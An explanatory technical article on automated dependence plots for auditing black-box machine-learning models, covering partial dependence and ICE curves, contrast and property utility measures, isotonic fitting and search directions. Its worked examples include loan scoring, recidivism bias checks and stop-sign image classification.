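# Searching for the direction and data point that expose a model's worst behaviour

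## Response curves of a black-box model and what averages hide

Automated dependence plots are a method for finding unusual behaviour in a trained machine-learning model. The method takes an actual input, changes it step by step in some direction and records how the model's output responds. A search tries many inputs and directions, then returns the most unusual response it finds as a line graph. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Leqi and colleagues, 2020) presented the method at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The same five researchers, from Purdue, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Chicago, titled their first draft *Diagnostic Curves for Black Box Models* (2019). Their work builds on two older kinds of graph, the partial dependence plot and the individual conditional expectation curve, which show how a model's prediction changes with one feature of the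 input.

### Why test accuracy can miss rare bad behaviour

Developers usually judge a trained model by its test accuracy. They hold back some cases whose correct answers they know, run the model on those cases and count the share of correct predictions. With $n$ cases, correct answers $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, the figure is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i],$$

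where the bracket contributes 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This is an average, and a fault that affects few cases barely moves it. If a bank tests a loan-scoring model on 10,000 past applications and the model badly misjudges 20 of them, those 20 errors lower the accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

Other faults do not affect the average. A lender may want to check that a higher income, with everything else the same, does not lower an applicant's score. Each applicant in the test data has one income and one recorded outcome, so the data contain no case of the same person earning more. A model could predict every recorded outcome correctly and still give an applicant a lower score if their income rose.

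A fault can even raise a model's measured accuracy. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recall a medical risk model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that gave asthma patients a lower risk of complications. It did so because doctors treat such patients aggressively and the model did not account for the treatment. The model's predictions would hold up on test cases from the same records, but a hospital that used its scores to decide who needs less care would do harm.

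In the 2019 draft, Inouye and colleagues trained five models on German loan applications: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine, gradient-boosted trees and a deep neural network. All five reached a test accuracy close to 62 per cent, so a bank choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer any of them. For each model, the researchers then searched 100 randomly drawn applications, one feature at a time, for the case where the score was furthest from monotonic, that is, from only rising or only falling as the feature increased. The gradient-boosted trees stayed nearly monotonic even in the worst case found, while the other four models were far from it. Because the search covered only 100 applications, it gives only an estimate of how badly each model can behave.

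### Black box, data point and response curve

A loan-scoring model takes $d$ numbers about an application, called features, such as monthly income, amount requested, loan duration in months and the applicant's age. We write the features as a vector $x$ and the model's score as $f(x)$, where a higher score means a better prospect of repayment.

The model is a black box if the person checking it can submit any $x$ and read off $f(x)$, but does not use the model's inner workings or its gradients (the rates at which the score changes with each feature). Inouye and colleagues work under this restriction so that the method also covers private models, models spread over several machines, and models such as boosted trees, whose output moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. The checker therefore learns about $f$ only at the inputs submitted, and the values of $f$ between them could be anything.

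A data point, written $x_0$, is the actual input at which a probe starts: here, one real application. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1 that fixes which features change together, and in what proportion. Moving a distance $t$ away from the data point gives the input $x_0 + tv$, and the model's score along the way is the response curve:

$$r(t) = f(x_0 + tv).$$

Suppose an applicant earns 2,000 a month, wants to borrow 5,000 over 24 months and is 30 years old, so that $x_0 = (2000, 5000, 24, 30)$. The direction $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ changes only income, and at $t = 500$ the model scores the same application with an income of 2,500. The direction $v = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6)$ changes duration and age together, and at $t = 10$ the loan runs for 32 months and the applicant is 36. A lender would hope to see the score rise steadily with income, so a dip between 2,500 and 3,000 would need an explanation.

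Every value on a response curve is an actual output of the model. Many popular explanation methods instead fit a simple formula to the model near one case. Inouye and colleagues object that the user often does not know how well the formula fits or how far from that case it holds.

### Partial dependence plots and individual curves

For a long time analysts mostly looked at such curves in averaged form. Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), a paper on building an accurate predictor out of many small decision trees. To draw the plot for income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to the same value, say 1,000, leaves all their other features alone, runs the model on everyone and averages the scores. The analyst then does the same at 1,500, at 2,000 and so on, and joins up the averages. For feature $j$ at the value $s$,

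$$\mathrm{PD}_j(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s,\, x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all the features of data point $i$ except feature $j$. The plot answers the question of what the model would predict on average if everyone had the income $s$.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, is

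$$\mathrm{ICE}_{i,j}(s) = f(s,\, x_{i,-j}),$$

one curve for each data point. It is the response curve that starts at $x_i$ and runs in the direction of feature $j$ alone, with the horizontal axis marked in units of the feature instead of the distance $t$. The average of the $n$ ICE curves is the partial dependence plot.

How much information the averaging loses depends on the model. If the score is a sum of one term for income and another for everything else, all the ICE curves have the same shape at different heights, and their average has that shape too. The average can mislead when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Friedman called the average a useful summary only if the curve's shape does not depend too strongly on the other features, and suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen cases as a check.

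A simulation by Goldstein and colleagues makes the loss plain. They drew three features uniformly between −1 and 1 and generated the outcome as

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}.$$

When $X_3$ is zero or more, the two terms in $X_2$ add up to $+5X_2$. When $X_3$ is negative, only $-5X_2$ remains. About half the data fall on each side, so the two slopes cancel. With $X_1$ at zero and the noise left out, the values are:

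| $X_2$ | Curve if $X_3 \ge 0$ | Curve if $X_3 < 0$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The researchers fitted boosted trees to 1,000 such observations. The partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was essentially flat, while the ICE curves split into one group that rose and another that fell. In a loan model, $X_2$ might be the duration of the loan and $X_3$ the applicant's savings. A bank that looked only at the average would conclude that duration does not matter, even though it strongly affects the prediction for every applicant.

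The example also shows a gap in Friedman's advice. He considered averaging safe for models that multiply a function of the chosen feature by a function of the other features. Apart from the small $X_1$ term, the simulated outcome is such a product, with $X_2$ multiplied by either $+5$ or $-5$. The multiplier averages to zero, so averaging removes the whole effect of $X_2$.

The effect is milder in real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict median home prices in Boston census tracts and varied the age of the homes. The partial dependence plot was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. When they shifted the ICE curves to start from a common point, some rose and others fell, and the differences between them reached about 14 per cent of the range of prices. Greater age tended to raise the predicted price in tracts where homes had many rooms and lower it where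 they had few.

A rare fault can disappear from an average even when opposite effects don't exactly cancel it. If the score drops by 0.5 for 20 applicants out of 10,000 and doesn't change for the rest, the average drops by 0.001, too little to notice on a graph.

Liu and Hiabu (2026) state in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that a feature's partial dependence function contains a constant and the feature's own main effect, but no information about its interactions. People can exploit this limitation to mislead. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025), a paper on a tool for displaying interactions, cites work by Xin and colleagues on manipulating single-feature partial dependence plots to conceal discrimination.

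Individual curves, like the average curve, are made by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed, which can produce impossible inputs. In the bicycle-rental data that Kleinau and colleagues use, changing the month without the season can produce a July day labelled as winter, and the model's output for that input may mean little.

### How analysts use the plots now

Both plots remain standard tools, but other methods are more popular in several fields. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that researchers in credit scoring mostly study LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, and SHAP, which divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. It lists partial dependence plots among the alternatives. In medicine, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviewed 121 studies and found 61 that used some explanation method. Of these,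 45 ranked features by importance, nine used SHAP and one used partial dependence plots.

Current advice for analysts who use the plots is to show the average and the individual curves side by side. Padmanabhan and colleagues illustrate why with a random forest that predicts heart disease from the records of 1,189 patients. One feature measures a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise. As it increases, the predicted risk moves in only one direction for some patients but follows a U shape for others, and the average hides this difference. For engineers who replace slow simulations with fast learned models, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with system-wide trends and then using the curves of particular cases to examine failure modes and anomalies, which works well once the engineer knows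 which cases to look at.

### Too many curves, and one feature at a time

Finding those cases by eye takes a long time, because $n$ data points and $d$ features produce $n \times d$ curves. The German loan data hold 1,000 applications with seven numeric features, which gives 7,000 curves. Looking at each for ten seconds would take more than 19 hours, and a commercial lender might have a thousand times as many applications. Drawing all the curves for a feature in one plot doesn't help much, because a single odd curve is easy to miss among the overlapping lines. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that such plots become unreadable with too many cases.

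The usual shortcut was to sort the plots by variance or range and look first at those in which the output moved most. This finds influential features, but a model can also behave badly where a feature has little influence. For example, a bank might record two applicants' scores at five rising levels of income. The first applicant's scores are 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, with a variance of 0.045. The second applicant's are 0.50, 0.55, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.50, with a variance of 0.001. Sorting by variance puts the first curve, which rises steadily as it should, far ahead of the second, in which the score falls from 0.55 to 0.45 as income increases.

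Later tools help sort the plots, but the analyst still has to look through a grid of them. *PDPilot*, from Northeastern University, ranks and filters the plots and groups similar ICE curves. Its developers studied how seven practitioners used it.

The other limit is that an ICE curve changes only one feature, and a fault may depend on two. For example, a model might cut the score sharply only if the loan runs for more than 36 months and the applicant is under 25. For the 30-year-old with a 24-month loan, lengthening the loan alone doesn't trigger the cut because the applicant is too old, and lowering the age alone doesn't trigger it because the loan is too short. Both single-feature curves are flat, and the drop appears only when duration and age change together.

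Analysts can draw a partial dependence plot for two features as a surface. According to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, one or two features is the practical limit because people struggle to interpret more, and analysts usually choose them from among the most important. A feature that matters little overall but a great deal to a few applicants is therefore unlikely to be plotted.

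Inouye and colleagues designed their method to address these two limits. It uses a utility measure to score how unusual or relevant each response curve is, and it allows directions that change several features at once. It then searches jointly for the direction and data point whose curve scores highest.

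## Utility measures: scoring how unusual a response curve is

The utility measure $U$ scores each response curve so that the search can compare them. "Utility" refers to how useful a curve is to the person checking the model, so a high score may mean bad behaviour. Inouye and colleagues define two families of utility measures. A contrast utility measures how far a response curve is from that of a second model. A property utility measures how far the curve is from the nearest curve with an expected property, such as always rising.

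Both use a loss $\mathcal{L}(p, q)$, a formula for the gap between two outputs. The usual choices are the squared loss $(p-q)^2$ and the absolute loss $|p-q|$. The worked figures below use the squared loss, which gives one large gap more weight than several small ones with the same total.

### Contrast utility: departure from a second model

Let $g$ be the second model. The contrast utility adds up the loss between $f$ and $g$ along the whole response curve:

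$$U_c(x_0, v) = \int_a^b \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_0+tv),\; g(x_0+tv)\big)\,dt.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how far the probe moves from the data point in each direction, and they depend on the range of the data. In practice, a program queries both models at a grid of points between $a$ and $b$ and sums the losses. This requires only the models' outputs, so $g$ can be a black box too.

The simplest $g$ is the constant $g(x) = f(x_0)$, the model's score for the unchanged application. The utility is then high when the changes move this applicant's score far from its starting value. For one German loan application, Inouye and colleagues searched for the curve that differed most from this constant. The curve they found changed the loan's duration and the applicant's age together, and also switched the credit history from "critical account" to "all credits paid back". These three features had the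 most influence on this applicant's score.

A bank might instead set $g$ to a linear model that it already uses and whose coefficients its experts have checked. The search then returns the applicant and the change for which a proposed replacement differs most from the trusted model. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) also compares a model with a reference that people regard as safe, but looks for the largest single deviation. However, the bank wants a new model because the old one misses something, so the curve with the highest utility may show where the new model improves on it most.

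The same ambiguity arises if $g$ is a competing model, for instance when a random forest is compared with a neural network. The utility shows where the two disagree, but not which is wrong. Two models trained on the same flawed records can also share a fault, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### Testing an explanation against the model

The second model can also be an explanation of the first, that is, the simple formula that an explanation method fits near one case. A gradient-based explanation, for example, amounts to the formula

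$$g(x) = f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0),$$

where $\nabla f(x_0)$ is the model's gradient at the data point. Along a direction $v$ this becomes $f(x_0) + t\,\nabla f(x_0)\cdot v$, a straight line that touches the response curve at $t = 0$. Whoever builds the explanation has to obtain the gradient somehow, but the search only queries the finished formula.

Inouye and colleagues ran this check on a loan model, plotting the model's score against loan duration alongside the explanation's straight line. The line stayed close to the model's scores for durations above 46 months but was far from them below 46. An applicant who used the explanation to estimate their score for a much shorter loan could therefore get a badly wrong answer.

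The figure of 46 applies only to this one application and model. Any response curve that bends will also eventually depart from its tangent, so a high utility in this test is, by itself, little evidence of how good or bad the explanation is. The plot is more informative because it shows the range of durations over which someone could rely on the formula.

### A recidivism model compared with itself

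Courts and parole boards in the United States have used models that estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. To check such a model for racial bias, Inouye and colleagues made the second model out of the first. They set

$$g(x) = f(\sigma(x)),$$

where $\sigma$ flips the recorded race and leaves every other feature alone. The contrast utility then measures how much the risk score depends on race as some other feature varies. If the model ignores race, $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere and the utility is zero.

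They trained a support vector machine on North Carolina records from 1978 and 1980 and plotted the two scores against time served. The effect of time served on the risk score differed by race. The bias also changed direction, with the model giving one race the higher risk over part of the range and the other race the higher risk over another part. They repeated the check for gender and for a second person and again found that the gap was far from uniform.

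A single average can hide a reversal like this. Suppose the gaps between the two scores at five sentence lengths are 0.10, 0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. Their mean is zero, which suggests no bias. The squared loss ignores the sign of each gap, so they don't cancel, and the mean squared gap is 0.005.

Inouye and colleagues caution that the check does not formally assess whether the model is fair, and that it ignores dependencies between race and the other features, which anyone drawing serious conclusions would have to consider. A person's neighbourhood, schooling and number of past arrests may all be related to race. Flipping race alone keeps those features fixed, so the resulting person may be unlike anyone in the data, and the check misses any influence race has through them. This matters most when the utility is low, because Inouye and colleagues count the absence of any strongly deviating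 curve as evidence that the model is not biased. But a model that never receives race as an input gets a utility of exactly zero on every curve, even if it uses postcode as a close substitute for race. They mention that a checker could flip such a proxy instead, but do not pursue the idea.

### Property utility: departure from the nearest acceptable curve

Often the checker has no second model, only an expectation about the shape of the curve. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of all acceptable curves, each a function $h(t)$ of the distance along the direction. The property utility is the loss that remains after choosing the acceptable curve that fits best:

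$$U_p(x_0, v) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \int_a^b \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_0+tv),\; h(t)\big)\,dt.$$

It is zero if the response curve is itself acceptable and grows as the curve moves away from every member of the class.

The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ decides what counts as unusual. If it contains only straight lines, the utility measures bending. If it contains all monotone curves, it measures reversals and ignores how steep or bent the curve is. A third option is the class of Lipschitz-bounded curves, whose slope never exceeds a limit $L$ in either direction:

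$$\left|\frac{h(t_2)-h(t_1)}{t_2-t_1}\right| \le L \quad\text{for all } t_1 \ne t_2.$$

The utility then picks out abrupt changes. In one illustration, Inouye and colleagues set $L = 5$ on an interval rescaled to length 1, so the score on an acceptable curve could change by at most 0.05 over any hundredth of the interval.

Sorting plots by variance, the older practice, is the special case where $\mathcal{H}$ contains only flat lines and the loss is squared. The best-fitting flat line is then the mean of the curve, and its average loss is the variance. Sorting by variance therefore treats a flat response as the only acceptable one, even though lenders want a score to depend on income.

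### Fitting rising curves and curves of limited slope

Each property utility contains a small fitting problem, and the program must solve it afresh for every curve it scores. For rising curves the problem is isotonic regression. With scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at increasing values of $t$, the task is to find

$$\min_{\hat y}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y_1 \le \hat y_2 \le \dots \le \hat y_n.$$

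The standard way to solve it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, and *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (2024), a paper on learning theory, gives the steps. Each score starts as its own block. Wherever one block's average is higher than the next block's, the algorithm merges the two and assigns the merged block the average of all its scores. It stops when no block's average is higher than the next block's. The result is the exact solution.

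A loan model might give an applicant scores of 0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70 at five evenly spaced incomes. The score falls only once, from 0.50 to 0.30. The algorithm replaces those two scores with their average, 0.40, so the fit becomes 0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, which never falls. The model's scores differ from the fit by 0.10 at two incomes, so the mean squared departure is $(0.01 + 0.01)/5 = 0.004$. One merge can lead to another. If the fourth score had been 0.34, it would have been below the average of 0.40, and the algorithm would have pooled the second, third and fourth scores at 0.38.

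The number of steps in a monotone fit grows only linearly with the number of scores. In *Monotone Regression*, Busing gives a short, fast implementation and notes that its speed benefits algorithms that use such fits as a subroutine. A search over response curves is one such algorithm and may need thousands of fits.

For curves of limited slope, Inouye and colleagues use constrained least squares. They describe the fitted curve by its starting value $\hat y_1$ and the slope $s_i$ of each segment between neighbouring grid points, so that

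$$\hat y_k = \hat y_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k}(t_i - t_{i-1})\,s_i.$$

The program then minimises $\sum_k (y_k - \hat y_k)^2$ subject to $-L \le s_i \le L$, leaving the starting value free. Limiting the slope between neighbouring points also limits the slope between any two points, because the latter is a weighted average of the slopes in between. Replacing the constraint with $s_i \ge 0$ turns the problem back into isotonic regression.

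With a limit of 0.2 per income step, the nearest acceptable curve to the five scores is 0.25, 0.45, 0.35, 0.55, 0.70. This curve no longer has the two jumps of 0.30, but it still dips in the middle because a slope limit allows falls as well as rises.

The next table compares these scores with a second applicant's, which rise steadily (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9). Each entry is the mean squared difference from the nearest acceptable curve.

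| Acceptable curves | Dipping curve | Steady curve |
|---|---|---|
| Flat lines (variance) | 0.0344 | 0.0800 |
| Rising curves | 0.0040 | 0 |
| Straight lines | 0.0102 | 0 |
| Change of at most 0.2 per step | 0.0020 | 0 |
| Change of at most 0.1 per step | 0.0093 | 0.0200 |

Variance ranks the steady curve first, while the rising-curve utility ranks the dipping one first. The last two rows also rank the curves in opposite orders, although both use the same kind of property. The steady curve climbs by 0.2 at every step, which is just within the looser limit but twice the stricter one. A checker who picks $L$ carelessly may therefore get a different "worst" applicant from a colleague who picked a slightly different value.

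Monotonicity is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean "always rising" or "either always rising or always falling". If the model lowers an applicant's score steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as income increases, the curve's utility is zero under the looser definition. If only rising curves count as monotone, the best fit is a flat line at 0.5 and the utility is 0.08. A lender checking income needs the stricter definition. The software can make this choice without the user noticing. According to scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression*, an "auto" setting chooses between rising and falling from the rank correlation of the data, which doesn't always give the closer fit. For the scores 0.90, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, the rank correlation is slightly positive because most of the curve rises. The rising fit leaves a mean squared departure of about 0.085, while a falling fit would leave less than 0.0002.

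Other researchers treat monotonicity as pass or fail. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a procedure that learns a readable model from a black box's answers, searches that model for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, and checks each pair on the black box. The researchers tested the procedure on 90 models. A confirmed pair shows that the black box is not monotone, but it does not distinguish a drop of 0.001, which a lender might ignore, from a drop of 0.3. The property utility distinguishes them, and the plotted curve shows at which incomes the drop occurs.

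### The best case for the model on its worst curve

A search that uses a property utility solves two problems with opposite aims, one inside the other:

$$\max_{x_0,\,v}\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\int_a^b \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_0+tv),\;h(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The inner minimum compares each response curve with the acceptable curve that fits it best. The outer maximum selects the response curve for which this best fit is worst. A positive result means that no acceptable curve matches the selected response curve, which is a stronger finding than a mismatch with one particular curve.

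The order of the two steps matters. Suppose one applicant's score rises with income from 0.1 to 0.5 and another's rises in parallel from 0.5 to 0.9. Both curves are acceptable, so the measure is zero for each. If the checker had to choose one rising curve in advance and compare both applicants with it, the best choice would lie halfway between their curves, 0.2 from each, giving a mean squared departure of 0.04. The model would look faulty only because the applicants start from different levels.

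Economists have used the same construction to test theories of human choice. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, look for inputs that no version of a theory can fit. Their main example is expected utility theory, according to which people choose the gamble with the highest average value to them, where each person may value sums of money differently. (This "utility" has nothing to do with the $U$ above.) The theory thus allows a whole class of predictions, one for each way of valuing money. A neural network $\hat f$, trained on records of people choosing between gambles, stands in for actual behaviour. With $f_\theta$ for one version of the theory and $\ell$ for the loss, their program is

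$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\;\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\;\hat f(x_i)\big).$$

The method starts with a single choice and increases $n$ until even the best-fitting version of the theory has nonzero loss. The theory could still fit any smaller set of choices without loss.

A companion procedure in the same work used a simulated person to generate a pair of choices that shows this kind of failure. The person prefers a certain \$6.71 to a gamble that pays \$8.64 with probability 87 per cent and \$5.72 otherwise. In the second choice both options are worse. The safe one now has an 11 per cent chance of paying only \$6.44. The gamble's chance of paying \$5.72 has risen from 13 to 34 per cent, as if the person had a 24 per cent chance of simply being given \$5.72 and otherwise played the original gamble. The gamble has worsened more than the safe option, yet the person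 now switches to it. Someone very averse to risk could make the first choice and someone less averse the second, but no single way of valuing money in which more is always better accounts for both.

Mullainathan and Rambachan trust the neural network and test the theory, so an error in the network could look like a failure of the theory. They prove that their result can be off by an amount that depends on the network's largest error anywhere. They also tested 30 such pairs of choices, with two possible payoffs per gamble, in surveys with real payments. For 26 of the pairs, the share of respondents who contradicted the theory was statistically distinguishable from zero. A search over response curves tests the model itself, and the model's outputs are exact, but the checker has to trust the class of acceptable curves.

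### Why a high score can mislead

That trust can be misplaced. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), a paper on forcing models to be monotone, warns that someone might demand monotonicity of features that should not have it. Age is a plausible example in lending, if people in mid-career repay more reliably than the very young or the very old. A search for the least monotone curve in age would then rank the model's most accurate behaviour highest. The U-shaped risk curves that Padmanabhan and colleagues found for some heart patients raise the same difficulty. A doctor alerted to those patients by their high utility would still have to judge whether the shape makes medical sense.

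The utility also depends on the units of the feature that changes, because the distance $t$ is measured in those units and the integral grows with the length of the interval. If incomes run from 500 to 5,000 a month and ages from 20 to 70, the income interval is 4,500 long and the age interval 50. A constant departure of 0.1 then gives a utility of $0.1^2 \times 4{,}500 = 45$ for income and $0.1^2 \times 50 = 0.5$ for age. The model behaves equally badly in both, but the search would report income. In their 2019 draft, Inouye and colleagues rescaled the interval of every curve to run from 0 to 1, which turns the integral into an average and makes both utilities 0.01. The formula over $[a, b]$ needs some equivalent step, such as putting all features on a common scale beforehand.

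Averaging doesn't remove every effect of length. If a linear model's score rises with slope $s$ over an income range of width $W$, its average squared departure from the constant $f(x_0)$ is $s^2W^2/3$ for an applicant at the end of the range and $s^2W^2/12$, a quarter as much, for one in the middle. The model responds to income in the same way for both, so the search would choose the first applicant only because their income is extreme.

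The scale of the output matters in the same way. Reporting scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared loss by 10,000, so comparing two models' utilities means little unless both use the same scale. If there is a slope limit $L$, the checker has to rescale it too, or a model that passed before will fail.

Even the ranking of curves from one model can depend on the scale used for its scores. For example, the probability of repayment might drop from 0.55 to 0.45 for one applicant and from 0.99 to 0.97 for another. In probabilities, the first drop is five times the second. But many models work internally with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. On that scale the first drop is about 0.40 and the second about 1.12, because the second applicant's chance of default has tripled from 1 to 3 per cent. A lender with thin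 margins might care more about the second drop.

The utility also shares a weakness with the partial dependence plot. Integrating along a curve is a kind of averaging, so it dilutes a narrow fault just as averaging over applicants dilutes a rare one. A score that departs from the comparison by 0.5 over one hundredth of the interval has an average squared departure of 0.0025, the same as a score that departs by 0.05 everywhere. Yet the first departure might be a sharp drop at a particular loan duration that causes good applicants to be rejected, while the second might be a small offset of no consequence.

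Someone checking a model for sudden jumps can use a slope limit or write a different measure. The code that Inouye and colleagues published includes utilities for departures from constant, monotone and slope-limited behaviour, and users can add their own. But no formula can determine whether an odd curve is a mistake. When the search changed the loan applicant's credit history from "critical account" to "all credits paid back", the model's score fell. That could be a fault in the model, a quirk in how the bank recorded credit histories, or a real pattern among its borrowers, and it would take someone who knows the data to tell which.

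## Directions: which changes to an input are searched

A utility measure can only score the curves that a search tries, so a checker must also choose which changes to an input to allow. Inouye and colleagues offer three options. The search can change a few raw features, such as income and age, move through the hidden coordinates of a model that generates realistic inputs, or vary the strength of known transformations, such as rotating a photograph. In every case the direction is a unit vector $v$. They recommend raw features when a person can read them, as in a loan application. For images, speech and medical scans, where one raw feature may be a single pixel, they recommend a generative model or transformations.

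### Sparse directions in the raw features

A sparse direction changes only a few features. The response curve is still $f(x_0 + tv)$, but the search may only use vectors that satisfy

$$\|v\|_2 = 1, \qquad \#\{i : v_i \neq 0\} \le k.$$

Inouye and colleagues set $k$ to 1, 2 or 3. They also let the search change at most one categorical feature, such as credit history. A categorical feature can't change gradually, so the search computes the entire curve with the new value. The curve then no longer passes through the applicant's actual score at $t=0$, and in their loan example it starts visibly lower.

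Limiting how many features change keeps the plot readable. If only income and age change, the horizontal axis can show both, and a reader can locate a dip at, say, an income of 2,500 and an age of 36. With all seven numeric features changing at once, the axis has no sensible label and nobody can tell which feature caused the dip. The search has to be constrained to produce a simple direction, because adding a little of another feature nearly always raises the utility slightly.

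A search limited to sparse changes can miss a fault that needs four simultaneous changes. This matters less if the search covers many data points, since another applicant may already have two of the four values and need only two changes.

### Why the units decide which direction wins

A direction that mixes income and age depends on the units of both. Take an applicant who earns 2,000 a month and is 30 years old, in data where incomes run from 500 to 5,000 and ages from 20 to 70. The vector $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ changes both features by the same number of units. If the curve stops as soon as either feature reaches the edge of its range, it covers the following values:

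| Units | Incomes on the curve | Ages on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Income in single currency units | 1,990 to 2,040 | 20 to 70 |
| Income in thousands | 500 to 5,000 | 28.5 to 33 |
| Each feature divided by its range | 1,100 to 5,000 | 20 to 63 |

This is practically an age curve when income is measured in single currency units, and practically an income curve when it is measured in thousands. Only the last row changes both features substantially.

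If a search could try every direction and averaged the utility over the interval, the units wouldn't matter, because the same straight lines through the applicant exist in any units and are only represented by different vectors. But a real search tries a limited number of directions. If it tries angles nine degrees apart, with income in single units, every mixed direction reaches the limit on age before income has moved by more than about 250. The search would therefore miss a fault that appears when income doubles and age rises by ten years.

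Dividing each feature by its range or standard deviation avoids the worst of this problem, but the scaling is still a choice. Adding one applicant with an income of 50,000 would widen the income range about elevenfold and again change the relative weights of the features for everyone else.

### Directions in the latent space of a generative model

Changing two or three pixels of a photograph adds specks and tells a person very little. A generative model offers more meaningful changes. It is a function $G$ that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an input resembling its training data. The search finds the latent vector $z_0$ that reproduces the data point and moves from there:

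$$r(t) = f\big(G(z_0 + tv)\big), \qquad G(z_0) \approx x_0.$$

A straight line in the latent space becomes a curved path through the inputs, and $G$ can produce every input on that path. Inouye and colleagues suggest two kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a latent vector, and a decoder, which serves as $G$. The encoder only approximately inverts the decoder, so the curve at $t=0$ gives the score of a reconstruction, which may differ slightly from the score of the original. A normalising flow is invertible by construction, so it has no such error.

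The latent space also has fewer coordinates to search. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 raw values, while a latent vector for such images can be far shorter. Sparsity matters less here because latent coordinates have no names that could label an axis. A person would instead judge the result from the pictures generated along the curve. If a digit classifier's answer changes from 3 to 8 while the picture still plainly shows a 3, the classifier is wrong, but if the loops of the 3 have closed by then, the change is correct.

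The pictures also help to separate the classifier's faults from the generative model's. A decoder may produce blurred or malformed digits far from $z_0$, and a drop in the classifier's confidence on them is reasonable. Gaps in what $G$ can generate are harder to notice. If $G$ never generates an unusual way of writing 7, no latent direction leads to it, and the search can't find a fault that affects only people who write 7 that way.

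### Rotating, blurring and brightening a stop sign

With known transformations, the checker names the changes in advance. Let $\lambda^{(i)}_s$ be transformation number $i$ at strength $s$, where 0 leaves the image alone and 1 applies the full effect. Applying $k$ of them in a fixed order gives

$$r(t) = f\Big(\lambda^{(k)}_{t v_k}\big(\cdots\lambda^{(2)}_{t v_2}(\lambda^{(1)}_{t v_1}(x_0))\cdots\big)\Big), \qquad v_i \in [0,1],\; \|v\|_2 = 1.$$

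If full rotation means 180 degrees, a direction made of rotation alone turns the image upside down at $t=1$. An equal mix of rotation and blur reaches 71 per cent of full strength in each, so it turns the image by about 127 degrees. The definition of full strength therefore affects the search result, just as the units of income do. If the checker defines full blur as barely noticeable, the search will rarely find that blur is the worst change. Strengths can't be negative, so a search that can brighten an image can't darken it unless the checker adds darkening to the list.

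Inouye and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to 97 per cent test accuracy on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of road-sign photographs. They then took an image of a stop sign and searched over mixtures of five transformations: rotation, blur, brightness, desaturation and contrast. All of these produce images unlike the training data.

The network responded most strongly when contrast and brightness changed together. This was expected, because that combination gradually removes almost everything visible on the sign. A reverse search, for the direction with the weakest response, returned a mixture of saturation and contrast. The network apparently recognised the sign without using its colour. This may be harmless for stop signs, because they are the only eight-sided road signs in Germany, but it is little evidence about signs for which colour matters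 more.

Rotation produced the least monotone response. The network failed when the stop sign was partly turned but recognised it again when it was almost upside down. Inouye and colleagues concluded that the network relies on a white horizontal region and not on the letters themselves. The band of white lettering is level again only after a half turn, which fits this explanation. The outline alone can't explain the result, because an octagon looks the same after every 45-degree turn, and a network that relied on the outline should also have recovered at 45 and 90 degrees. The explanation is still an inference from one curve, and a checker could test it directly by painting over the letters and querying the network again.

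### Impossible inputs and the pull of the maximum

Changing some features while holding the rest fixed can produce impossible inputs, like the July day labelled as winter. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Varying pregnancy alone makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. A search over loan applications might lower an applicant's age to 22 while leaving their employment history at 30 years.

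Impossible inputs distort a search more than an average. Suppose 70 out of 7,000 response curves include impossible inputs. Those curves make up only one per cent of an average. But no training data constrained the model on those inputs, so its most erratic behaviour may well be on those 70 curves, in which case a search for the maximum would return one of them.

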